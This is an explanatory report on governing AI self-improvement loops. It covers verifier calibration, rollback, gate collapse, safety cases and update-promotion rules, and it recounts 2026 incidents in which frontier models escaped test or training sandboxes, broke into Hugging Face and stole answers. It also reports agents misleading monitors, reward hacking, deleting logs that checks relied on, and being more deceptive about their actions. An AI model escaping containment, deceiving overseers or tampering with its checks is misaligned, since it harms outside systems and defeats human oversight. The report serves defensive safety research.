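The calculation also assumes the reference is correct. For 76 of the 80 trajectories, the reference was the database comparison alone. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark's checks in *Veritas* and found 24 airline tasks whose model solution leaves the database unchanged. For 23 of them, no other check counted towards the score, so an agent that did nothing received full marks. An update that made the agent less willing to act might not lower its score on such tasks, and a verifier that always agreed with the reference would also approve the update.

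The benchmark's predecessor had further problems. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 airline tasks, including answers that contradicted the airline's own policy. Some of these may not be in τ²-bench. Wang and Qi do not report how many of their 20 test tasks have either kind of fault.

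### How completely a change can be undone

Wang and Qi then measure how easily the platform can recover from a bad change, starting with whether undoing it needs a new approval. If the platform kept the old prompt, it only has to restore that prompt. If it fine-tuned a model and kept no copy of the earlier weights, it has to generate a new change meant to reverse the old one, and that change must pass the same gate that approved the bad change.

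Restoration fidelity is the share of a fixed set of tasks that have the same outcome after the undo as before the change. Blast radius is the share whose outcome while the change is live differs from the original agent's. If an agent solved a task before the change, failed it while the change was live and solved it again after the undo, the task would count towards both.

The agent and the simulated customer both vary slightly between runs, so some outcomes differ even without any change to the system. Wang and Qi therefore compared the original agent with itself. Outcomes differed on 5% of the 20 test tasks and, in a separate comparison, on 8% of all 50 airline tasks. Only differences beyond these levels count as effects of a change.

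### The two-condition rule

Under the rule, a change may go live without human sign-off only if the platform has kept the old version, measured the verifier's strength and found it adequate. If either condition is not met, the platform refuses to decide and records the reason, so a person can see why the change is waiting. A refusal is different from a rejection, which means the change did worse.

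| Change | Old version kept? | Verifier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, tool definition or skill | Yes | Treated as measured and adequate | May go live unattended |
| Model weights, with the previous adapter kept | Yes | A language model of a kind that can fail unnoticed | Needs human sign-off |
| Model weights, with no earlier copy | No | Any | Needs human sign-off |
| Filter that removes examples from training data | Yes | None that works reliably | Switched off |

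(An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model, which an operator can swap without altering the rest.)

The platform can undo a weight update as easily as it can undo a prompt edit, by switching back to the previous adapter. Weight updates still need human sign-off because Wang and Qi do not trust the verifier that approves them. With a better verifier, the rule could also allow weight updates to run without a human.

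Neither condition can make up for the other. A strong verifier still makes occasional mistakes, and without a stored copy the platform may be unable to reverse them. With a stored copy but a useless verifier, the platform would keep installing changes at random and removing them again. Some bad changes might never be removed, because someone has to notice them first, and the platform relies mainly on the same verifier that approved them.

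How strong a verifier must be to approve changes without a human remains an open question. In the airline experiments, verifiers began to do harm below a strength of 0.41 when the gate averaged 60 runs for each candidate, 0.56 with 30 runs and 0.49 with 15. Wang and Qi conclude that each platform must set its own threshold and repeat the calibration when the number of runs changes. They do not publish Uniphore's threshold or the strength of the verifiers that approve its prompt, tool and skill edits, so outsiders cannot check whether the edits now running unattended satisfy the rule.

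### A gate that always gave the same score

The case for measuring a verifier comes from a fault in Uniphore's platform. Before fine-tuning a model, the platform builds a training set of examples from a few seed tasks. A language model scores the set's diversity from 0 to 1, and the platform does not train on a set that scores too low. The platform prompts the model to reward sets with many seed tasks and penalise those in which a few tasks supply most of the examples. Because this gate always returned a score, Uniphore had assumed that it worked.

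Wang and Qi sent it training sets whose balance they had fixed by hand, in 1,720 calls covering different models, prompts and agents. These are some of the average scores:

| Seed tasks | Prompt | Most even mix | Largest seed task supplies 67% | Largest supplies about 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | As deployed | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | All information about balance removed | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
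| 3 | With a numerical limit | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 6 | As deployed | 0.938 | 0.445 | 0.371 |
| 6 | All information about balance removed | 0.842 | 0.891 | 0.832 |
| 6 | With a numerical limit | 0.919 | 0.098 | 0.094 |

With six seed tasks, the deployed gate correctly gave unbalanced sets much lower scores. With three, it returned exactly 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the set was. Wang and Qi call this silent gate collapse because the gate produces a plausible score and no error message, even though the score no longer reflects what it is supposed to measure. It happened in 9 of the 37 configurations they tested.

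The collapse would have been hard to predict. All nine cases used Claude Haiku 4.5, the model Uniphore had in production, but so did 33 of the 37 configurations, so the count alone does not show that this model caused the collapse. Better evidence comes from two larger Claude models, which did respond to the imbalance when given identical training sets. The agent mattered too. For a second agent, the production gate worked with three seed tasks and collapsed with four, five and eight.

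For three seed tasks, the score was a constant 0.250, so it carried no information about balance. Wang and Qi conclude that a gate can look healthy while it approves anything, but a constant score might just as well block every set. They do not give the platform's cut-off, so it is unclear whether any badly unbalanced set reached training.

They recommend two inexpensive tests. In the first, the operator deletes the property that the gate is meant to judge and checks whether the score changes, which took 40 calls in their case. The operator should repeat this test whenever the model, the prompt or the request format changes, because the earlier measurement of the gate's strength no longer applies.

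The second test checks that the settings the gate relies on have taken effect. Three of Uniphore's settings had not. The model's interface rejected forced tool calls when extended reasoning was on, and it did not accept temperature settings, which control how much the answers vary. Uniphore's own gateway dropped the required output format without reporting it.

Replacing the general instruction with a numerical limit fixed the gate. The new wording capped the score at 0.10 if one seed task supplied more than half of the examples. On matched inputs where one task exceeded that share, the gate scored 0.10 or lower in 30 of 30 runs, which it had never done under the original wording. However, a limit this exact hardly needs a language model, because a short program could apply it with no risk of collapse.

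A test of seven other language-model judges suggests that the problem extends beyond Uniphore. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, then made small edits to the claims. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. The judges kept their verdict for about 94% of the edits that should have made no difference, so they would have scored well on a check for consistent answers, but they changed it for only 32% of the edits that should have changed it.

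### Weak verifiers and bad choices

The rule also assumes that a weaker verifier lets worse changes through. To test this, Wang and Qi made verifiers of known strength by reversing a share of the reference's verdicts at random. Reversing 10% gave a strength of about 0.8, 30% gave 0.4 and 50% gave 0.

Each verifier chose among eight versions of the airline agent's prompt. Some were the loop's revisions. Wang and Qi made the others by deleting sections of the instructions, so that the versions would differ more in quality. Compared with the version a perfect verifier would have chosen, the chosen version's pass rate on the 20 held-out tasks was lower by 0.3 percentage points at a strength of 0.6, 1.6 points at 0.4 and 6.7 points at 0.

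The trend is in the expected direction, but it could easily be chance (one-sided *p* = 0.23). The version chosen by the perfect verifier was only 6.9 points better than the average one, so even choosing at random would lose little on average. Wang and Qi estimate that they would need about 220 held-out tasks to settle the question. They found no trend in the benchmark's retail tasks, where the versions were even more alike. For now, the main reason to think stronger verifiers lead to better choices is the argument that a verdict unrelated to quality cannot help select for quality.

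The loop's own measure of its progress was also unreliable, even with a perfect verifier. The version it selected scored 20 points higher on the training tasks than on the held-out ones. Part of that gap is probably luck from picking the best of several scores. The result is not statistically significant and did not recur in retail.

### Stored copies and regenerated undos

The evidence on undoing changes is clearer. After Wang and Qi restored a saved prompt, 95% of the held-out tasks had the same outcome as before the change, matching the rate for an unmodified agent. This is expected because the restored prompt is identical to the original, but it provides a standard for judging the alternative.

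They then hid the old prompt and asked the system to write an undo. Its three attempts restored the original outcome on 75%, 83% and 90% of the 30 training tasks, compared with 98% for the unchanged agent under the same conditions. The average shortfall was 16 percentage points, and each attempt was measurably worse than the unchanged agent.

The gate refused all three attempts because they passed only 52% to 57% of the training tasks, while the original prompt passed 62%. That gap could be due to chance, so the refusals may have been unjustified. On a live platform with no stored copy, they would have left the unwanted change in place until a person stepped in.

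The three undo prompts were close rewrites of one another, so they effectively tested one way of reversing a change. Wang and Qi did not try training a model back to its earlier behaviour, which could have worked better or worse.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Even a perfect rollback restores only the agent, so Wang and Qi measured how much a change affects before it is rolled back. They replaced the original prompt with admitted changes, one at a time, and ran each on all 50 airline tasks. They lost some of the data for one change. The other three altered the outcome of 24%, 28% and 24% of tasks, compared with 8% when nothing had changed. On average, the changes altered 17% of outcomes beyond this normal variation (95% confidence interval 8% to 27%).

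Suppose an airline's agent handles 10,000 similar tasks before the platform rolls back a change. About 2,500 would end differently than under the old prompt, but about 800 of those would have differed between runs even without the change. The change would account for the other 1,700 or so, with a plausible range of 800 to 2,700.

Some of these customers would be better off. Across the three changes, 20 outcomes went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass. If the 1,700 split in the same proportion, the new agent would fail about 900 tasks that the old one would have completed, and complete about 800 that the old one would have failed. The overall success rate would drop by only about one point, so an operator who watched that rate alone would see almost no sign that hundreds of customers got a worse result than before.

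If the agent wrongly cancelled a customer's booking, rollback would not restore it, which is why *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends procedures for compensating actions as well as rollback. Blast radius also counts every altered task equally, whether the agent gave an unhelpful answer or refunded the wrong amount. Wang and Qi treat blast radius as a lower bound and say that a platform must track real side effects at the point where the agent's tools act.

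The rule does not depend on blast radius, so a change that meets both conditions may go live without a human however many outcomes it alters and however many customers it reaches before anyone looks at the results. A strong verifier does not keep the blast radius small either, since the three changes in this experiment had all passed the gate with the benchmark's own reference as the verifier.

### Beyond prompt edits on a benchmark

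Wang and Qi tested only prompt edits end to end, on a benchmark rather than with real customers. They derived their verdicts on tools, skills and weights from the definitions. The lack of end-to-end testing matters most for weights, because fine-tuning can affect everything a model does, and nobody has measured the blast radius of such an update on this platform. The rule also comes from a single company, which applied it retrospectively to its own platform.

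The study leaves out adversarial and misaligned agents and considers only a gate that admits a bad change by mistake. Some agents in Anthropic's August study tried to mislead the monitor that approved their code, and a verifier's strength on ordinary trajectories does little to show how it would handle such attempts. Reward hacking could expose the same weakness without any intent to deceive. Wang and Qi suggest keeping the measurement up to date by re-scoring the same labelled trajectories. This would detect a change in the verifier but could miss a change in the work it judges.

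## Tests that reached real systems in 2026, and the safety cases proposed in response

Uniphore had trusted its training-data gate without testing it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that they had similarly trusted the boundaries around their most capable models. Models meant to work in closed environments reached the internet, and some broke into other organisations' systems.

The July incidents happened during evaluations, which score a model without changing it, but the September incident happened during a training run, where the model's behaviour can affect what it learns next.

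### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could exploit security flaws. It had made them less likely to refuse such work so that it could measure their full ability. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they took answers to the test from a production database. They also entered four accounts on other online services.

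In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as "highly isolated". The company had allowed one limited connection, for installing software, and wrongly believed the models could not use it to go any further. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had already flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to the agents but decided the evaluation could continue.

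OpenAI deactivated the prototype after the incident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also paused work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and it delayed its largest planned run for longer. During the delay, it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards, so the small runs served as a prototype for the large one.

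OpenAI made these pauses both because of the incident and because it had early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented the measures as part of a broader tightening of standards.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test the company based on the incident. The test gave models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation in a simulated environment, where they could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about Astra in this situation, but a model might still behave badly in circumstances the test did not reproduce.

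### An internet connection left open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own evaluations. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside organisation's test environment had an open internet connection by mistake, so the models did not have to break out of it.

In this case, the developers wrongly believed that the models had no internet access, and the prompt told Claude the same, which may have made real systems look like part of the exercise. One fictional target also shared its name with a real website. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also points to the models' behavior. Its preliminary view is that the models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to take harmful actions to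 complete a narrow task.

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By the end of August, the evaluations and most of the training had resumed.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Finally, they should confirm that the assigned task has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for another way to complete it.

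Anthropic also asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone has left a connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would be false in that case.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so sealing the sandbox would not have prevented the incident.

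### An incident inside a training run

On 20 September, a research model in training at OpenAI exploited a configuration error, gained limited internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had believed the training environment was cut off from the internet. Three weeks earlier, the company had restarted its largest reinforcement learning run under stricter security requirements, so its work over the summer had not removed every weakness.

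OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's later account. Training resumed on 1 October.

This was the only one of these incidents inside an improvement loop, in a broad sense of the term. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. There is usually no gate that accepts or rejects each adjustment. But if leaving the environment raises the model's score, training can make the model more likely to leave again.

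Anthropic tested how far such lessons can spread by training a model on 80 real training environments in which models could score well by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several publicly available Claude models. Anthropic chose the environments for their flaws, so the experiment shows that training on them can cause this behavior, but not how often ordinary training does.

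The September incident also tested OpenAI's monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had also run its records of the July incident through the expanded system, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point when the agents breached Hugging Face. The September result is stronger evidence because OpenAI expanded the system after July and already knew what the replayed records contained.

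### Attacking the boundary on purpose

After July, OpenAI removed many of the connections that a model might use to reach the internet, but kept some for logging, performance data and authentication. It then had its own agents look for ways out of its training environments. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

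They also escaped from virtual machines and found a way to communicate with one another when they should have been isolated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI had already spent months strengthening this infrastructure, so reviewing its design without attacking it would probably have left many of these faults in place. The company fixed the vulnerabilities it found and added monitoring for unauthorised collaboration.

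In October, OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages instead. Anthropic had begun restricting access for its newest models two weeks earlier, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that isolating AI systems by disconnecting whole data centres would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden on a company that did this alone.

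### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), "safe enough" means posing no unacceptable risk. The argument applies only to the stated setting, so a case for running a model in a sealed test environment does not justify giving it internet access. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries.

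*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed a safety case framework for decisions about training as well as deployment before the 2026 incidents. Among other arguments, a developer can claim that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that the controls around it are strong enough. A developer working with a small, weak model may need only the first argument. After July, OpenAI could hardly claim that its strongest models were unable to do harm, so it needed evidence about its controls and the models' behaviour.

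### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 29 September, nine days after the training incident, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposes that companies write a safety case before a frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the case should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring.

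The company should show that the alignment training run does not reward cheating. It should clean the training data and set graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment. It should also track whether models recognise tests, because good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model knows it is being tested. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, since rewarding reasoning that looks good could teach the model to hide its real intentions.

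For containment, the company should repeatedly attack its own sandboxes and the infrastructure around them, using versions of the model saved during training. The tests should cover every service the model could reach. For monitoring, the company should detect harmful actions as they happen, alert someone on call and store records where nobody can alter them.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the proposal also calls for several senior managers to review the safety case for a run, each with the power to veto it. Those in charge of the run should be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

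A safety case written only when a company is considering release would come too late for incidents like these. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype involved in July, and the September model was still in training. Training can also create behaviors that are harder to remove later. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking, then resumed from an earlier saved version.

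A faulty model can also affect other models before it is released, by generating their training data or grading their answers. OpenAI therefore wants companies to be able to trace these uses and remove their effects.

The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

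### A short case for a small prototype

Suppose a developer wants an agent to rewrite its own code in a sandbox for 48 hours. The claim might be that, during those 48 hours, the loop will not affect any system outside the sandbox. A short safety case could support it as follows:

| Assumption | Evidence | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach the internet | An engineer checks every connection just before the run, and the agent has already tried to escape from an identical sandbox under supervision | Any contact with an outside address |
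| Staff can stop an escape attempt in time | Staff stage attempts that the monitor's designers have not seen, and time the response | A staged attempt succeeds before anyone stops it |
| The stop control works | Staff use it during a practice run | Any part of the loop keeps running |
| The escape test still applies to the rewritten agent | Each new version takes the same tests of hacking ability and of respect for limits | A new version is clearly better at hacking or worse at respecting limits |

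The last assumption matters most in a self-improving system, because a successful loop can make its safety case outdated. If a new version fails that check, the developer should pause the loop and repeat the escape test with the new agent.

A newer model can also behave worse than its predecessor. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive about its actions than GPT-6 Astra and more willing to go beyond what users had authorised. The blogger thezvi quotes the company's head of safety systems on both problems in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

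The escape test also needs many attempts. An agent that fails to escape in 300 independent attempts could still have a true success rate of about 1%, by the same calculation as for a verifier's false admissions. At that rate, it would escape about ten times in 1,000 attempts. Anthropic notes that evaluators may run a test hundreds or thousands of times, and advises partners to test the sandbox at length before they begin.

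### Whether safety cases become paperwork

In its sketches of possible safety cases, Anthropic estimates that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages. A company could write all those pages without learning much about its system. A review process doesn't guarantee a good decision either. OpenAI's staff investigated the alert in June and let the evaluation continue, and Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

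One response is that a safety case should be an argument others can check, rather than a record that a team completed a procedure. Anthropic says a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe. A reviewer can then challenge a particular assumption or calculation. If the team states in advance what would invalidate the argument, staff also have a clear reason to stop a run, even when stopping is costly.

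OpenAI proposes to back the document with vetoes, performance reviews and automatic pauses. The automatic pause may be the most reliable because it doesn't depend on someone choosing to interrupt an expensive run. But the reviewers OpenAI names, such as research leaders, the head of safety and the chief scientist, all work for the company, which wants the run to succeed. thezvi is unsure whether the proposal would be enough, but thinks it would be a large advance if OpenAI fully implemented it.

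OpenAI has since taken some steps in that direction. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. It has also built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

By early December, OpenAI was calling for common standards requiring companies to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how these standards would be enforced. The same article reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it described as unrelated to any safety incident.

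OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its own figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

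## The constraints that make a prototype controlled

A developer planning a new improvement loop can learn from where the limits held and failed in six earlier cases:

| Case | What could the loop change? | What judged the changes? | What could the loop reach? | How could someone undo a change? | What did anyone test outside the loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Programming benchmarks | A sandbox with restricted network access | Return to a version in the archive | A full benchmark, another benchmark and other models |
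| AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule | One scoring function | A simulator of Google's data centres | The simulator, not the live fleet | Restore the old function | Recent data, then the live fleet |
| Anthropic's alignment researchers, August | Training methods for small models | Three to five benchmarks, after a monitor had read the code | A graphics processor and the web | Discard the trained model | A withheld benchmark, an automated audit and larger models |
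| Infinity Machine | Prompts, tools, skills and a playbook | A fixed kernel with five small tasks | Containers with no network by default | Restore a stored version | Hidden data for some research problems, but nothing for self-changes |
| Uniphore's platform | Prompts, tool definitions, skills and small models | A program or a language model | Live customers and business systems | Restore the old prompt or adapter, if the platform kept it | Prompt edits only, on a benchmark |
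| OpenAI's training run, September | A model's weights | Graders | The internet, through a configuration error | Return to saved weights | Attacks on the training environment, after the breach |

Uniphore's platform and OpenAI's training run could affect other people's systems, and going back to an earlier version would not reverse those effects. In the other four cases, an operator could discard a bad candidate and lose little more than the computing used on it.

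### Seven constraints

The cases point to seven constraints. Each was missing or weak somewhere:

| Constraint | What it prevents | How to check that it holds | Where it was missing or weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declared limit on what may change | An error spreads to a part nobody planned to test | Compare every protected file with its stored copy after each change | The Self-Improving Coding Agent could edit the program that monitored it |
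| A gate the loop cannot alter | The score rises because the measurement has changed | Submit changes known to be bad, and try to tamper with the gate and the records it reads | A Darwin Gödel Machine agent removed the log entries that a check relied on |
| Separate authority to propose and to approve | A proposer certifies its own work | Try to approve a change from the proposer's account | In Anthropic's August study, copies of the same model wrote the code and approved it |
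| Limits on access, compute and rounds | The loop harms outside systems, overspends or succeeds by luck after many attempts | Attack the boundary, and confirm that runs stop at their caps | OpenAI's training run had a route to the internet |
| A complete lineage record | Nobody can explain a result or find everything a bad change affected | Pick an old version at random, rebuild it and reproduce its score | Anthropic's two accounts of its April trial disagree about which method it tried on Sonnet 4 |
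| Tested rollback | A bad change stays in use | Make a change in a copy of the system, undo it and compare the behaviour | The Infinity Machine has never had to roll back a self-change |
| Stopping and promotion rules fixed in advance | People move the standard after seeing the result | Store a dated copy of the rules before the first run | OpenAI's staff investigated an alert in June and let the evaluation continue |

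Some of these constraints mainly protect people outside the prototype, especially the limits on access, the stopping rules and rollback. Others mainly protect the measurement, such as the fixed gate, the cap on rounds and the promotion rules. A developer has to check for both kinds of failure, because a prototype can have a sealed sandbox and a faulty score, or a good held-out test and an open network connection. In the Hugging Face incident, one gap led to both a real break-in and stolen test answers.

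A loop that edits prompts on a disconnected laptop can do little harm, so simple safety measures may be enough. It still needs sound measurement if anyone plans to act on the results.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a shorter list of four controls: boundaries on what a system may modify, a gate that tests changes before they take effect, independent authority to approve changes, and records that let people trace and correct them. The last control combines lineage and recovery. The boundaries also help protect the gate by stopping an agent from editing security tests or expanding its own permissions.

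Gong and colleagues' list doesn't limit compute or rounds, or require a stopping rule fixed in advance, because they ask how a system can remain safe while it keeps changing. A prototype needs these limits because it also has to produce a result that people can trust, and extra rounds, even if they do no harm, give a useless change more chances to look good.

Their controls require more in other respects. Suppose a coding agent finds a way around a permission check and saves it as a reusable skill. If a later model trains on the agent's work, it may learn the same shortcut, and deleting the skill will not remove the shortcut from the model. Gong and colleagues would trace everything derived from the bad update, isolate or retest it, and check whether the problem returns. A prototype also needs these controls as soon as a skill, dataset or model leaves it.

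Gong and colleagues also recommend keeping rejected candidates, because nobody can tell from the accepted changes alone whether selection has raised the risk. Suppose a gate chooses between two changes, one that causes harmful actions in 10% of cases and another that does so in 30%. If the gate always picks the riskier change because it completes more tasks, selection raises the average risk from 20% to 30%. The four controls are a proposal, and the paper reports no experiment on how well they work together.

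### Fixed parts that change anyway

A developer may declare part of a system fixed and later find that it has changed. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) reports such a case from tests of Tantular Cyber, a program that looks for security flaws in code on the user's computer. Conventional scanners determine what the program reports, and a small language model explains the findings in Indonesian.

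During a comparison of models, the software that ran them automatically switched two models to new weight files. The researchers had recorded the versions only at the start, so their report listed the wrong files for part of the run. They now plan to record an identifier for the weights with every response and exclude any run in which it changes.

A judge's standards can also drift even if nobody edits the judge. *Designer-RSI* (2026) describes a graphic design agent scored by a vision-language model whose scores varied between runs. Some runs were also easier because they happened to retrieve better stock images. The agent's gate therefore gives the old and new versions the same images and starting document, runs them in the same batch and has the judge compare the results in both orders.

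Protecting the gate's code is not enough if the loop controls the gate's inputs. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that moves its camera so that a slipping grasp is out of view. The survey also describes a simulated experiment in which an agent saved a faulty program for recognising success. Of the 699 attempts the program counted as successes, 91% were failures. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two comparable runs without the program reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

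### Setting the rules before the result

*MMLA* (2026), a proposed design for agents that learn from memory, defines a stop condition as a test, fixed in advance, that forces a particular response, such as rolling back or calling an outside reviewer. The condition becomes invalid if someone relaxes it after a bad result without recording a new protocol.

Ghifiardi and Rachman wrote down a promotion rule before they tried a shorter prompt for Tantular Cyber. They wanted the model's explanations to mention only code it had seen. The share of explanations that did so rose from 56% to 72%, though the difference could have been due to chance. But the rule also limited losses on other checks, and the advice on fixing flaws got worse in 12 matched cases and better in none, so they rejected the prompt.

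With the shorter prompt, the model cited no code in 8 of 80 explanations, and the score left those out, which accounts for part of the apparent gain. Counting them as failures lowers the score from 72% to 65%. The higher score might have been enough to promote the prompt without a rule that covered several checks.

In November 2026, they published a protocol for the first cycle of a self-improvement loop. A candidate must first pass hard gates, which forbid leaks of secret data, for example, and require the scanners' findings to stay exactly the same. What happens next depends on the strength of the evidence:

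- If the lower confidence bound on the gain exceeds a preset minimum, the candidate may become the default.
- If only the measured gain exceeds the minimum, users may opt in to the candidate.
- Otherwise, the candidate stays in research.

An independent evaluator controls the test data and freezes the protocol, and a separate release owner makes the final decision. Nobody may extend an inconclusive test in the hope of a better result.

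So far, Ghifiardi and Rachman have a protocol and baseline measurements, but they have not run the loop. The evaluator has yet to set some of the thresholds, including the minimum gain. They cannot reproduce their published baseline, in which 57% of explanations were properly grounded in the code, because they did not keep the individual outputs and the code version they recorded did not exist when the run began. They plan to measure a new baseline before testing any candidate.

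### A statistical rule for adopting updates

A promotion rule also has to allow for chance and errors in the gate. Subodh Lonkar, an independent researcher, proposes a rule that does both in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*. The developer freezes a candidate, then tests it on fresh tasks that nobody used to design it. On a separate sample, the developer compares the gate's scores with a trusted reference's, much as Wang and Qi do to measure a verifier's strength.

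Scores run from 0 to 1. Let *d* be the candidate's average gain according to the gate on *n* tasks, and let *b* be the average amount by which the gate overstates the gain on *m* other tasks. If *e* is the permitted chance of error in each estimate, a cautious lower bound on the real gain is

*L* = *d* − √(2 ln(1/*e*)/*n*) − *b* − √(8 ln(1/*e*)/*m*).

Suppose the gate reports a gain of 0.30 and overstates gains by 0.10, and *e* is about 0.005. *L* is then 0.13 with 20,000 tasks in each sample but −0.11 with 1,000, so the smaller samples don't show that the candidate is better, even though the measurements are the same.

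To be adopted, a candidate needs a large enough *L* on at least one main objective. Testing must also show that any loss in each ability the developer wants to protect is within a set tolerance. The developer compares the candidate with the current version on the main objectives, but with a fixed reference on the protected abilities to limit accumulated losses. If each update could lose 2 points relative to the one before, ten updates could lose 20. Replacing the reference requires a separate test, and any loss allowed in that test counts towards the total.

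A loop that tests many candidates will eventually accept a bad one by chance if each has the same error allowance. Lonkar therefore makes the allowance smaller each time. With a total error budget of *α* and *R* measures, each estimate for the *j*-th candidate gets

*e* = 3*α*/(π²*j*²*R*).

These allowances total at most *α*, however many candidates the loop produces. A candidate that passes must also meet fixed requirements, such as limits on its permissions, and then complete a small live trial before full adoption.

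Under Lonkar's formula, testers need 84,564 observations per measure to be reasonably sure of accepting a candidate whose real gain exceeds the required minimum by 0.10. By the hundredth candidate, they need 231,929.

Lonkar tested the rule only in simulation. When the gate overstated gains by 0.25, a version without the correction accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns, while the full rule accepted none. But when the calibration sample showed a bias of 0.05 instead of the true 0.25, the full rule accepted harmful candidates in all 3,000 campaigns. The guarantee therefore depends on a calibration sample that resembles the tasks in the real test.

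### The cost of a strict gate

Most developers will use a much less demanding check. *NIOCIS* (2026), a system that learns which step a tool-using agent should take next, keeps an update unless accuracy on about 380 validation examples falls by more than half a percentage point, which is just under two examples. This check refused 13 of 40 updates, 12 of which had reduced the number of correct answers by at least three, but it accepted 6 that had reduced it by one. The paper calls the limit a coarse safety threshold and does not claim it is a precise statistical test.

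A stricter gate can reject so many updates that the system stops learning. *When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) shows this with a simulated robot that learned to push objects. The robot started with two tasks and then faced eight more, one at a time. To pass the gate, an update had to improve performance on the current task by at least 5 percentage points without lowering it on any earlier task by more than 5.

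Ma and Wu tested two gates on the same 256 updates, with a budget of 2,000 trial runs for each decision. The conservative gate admitted no updates, while the other admitted 81 (31.6%), none of which broke the rules.

The conservative gate assumes that results could vary across their whole possible range. In one example with three comparisons, it needs 4,229 pairs of trials per comparison to show that an old skill is intact, even if the old and new versions give the same result every time. The less conservative gate uses how often the results actually differ, so 117 pairs with matching results are enough. With a budget of 20,000 trials, the less conservative gate admitted 229 of the 256 updates, while the conservative gate still admitted none.

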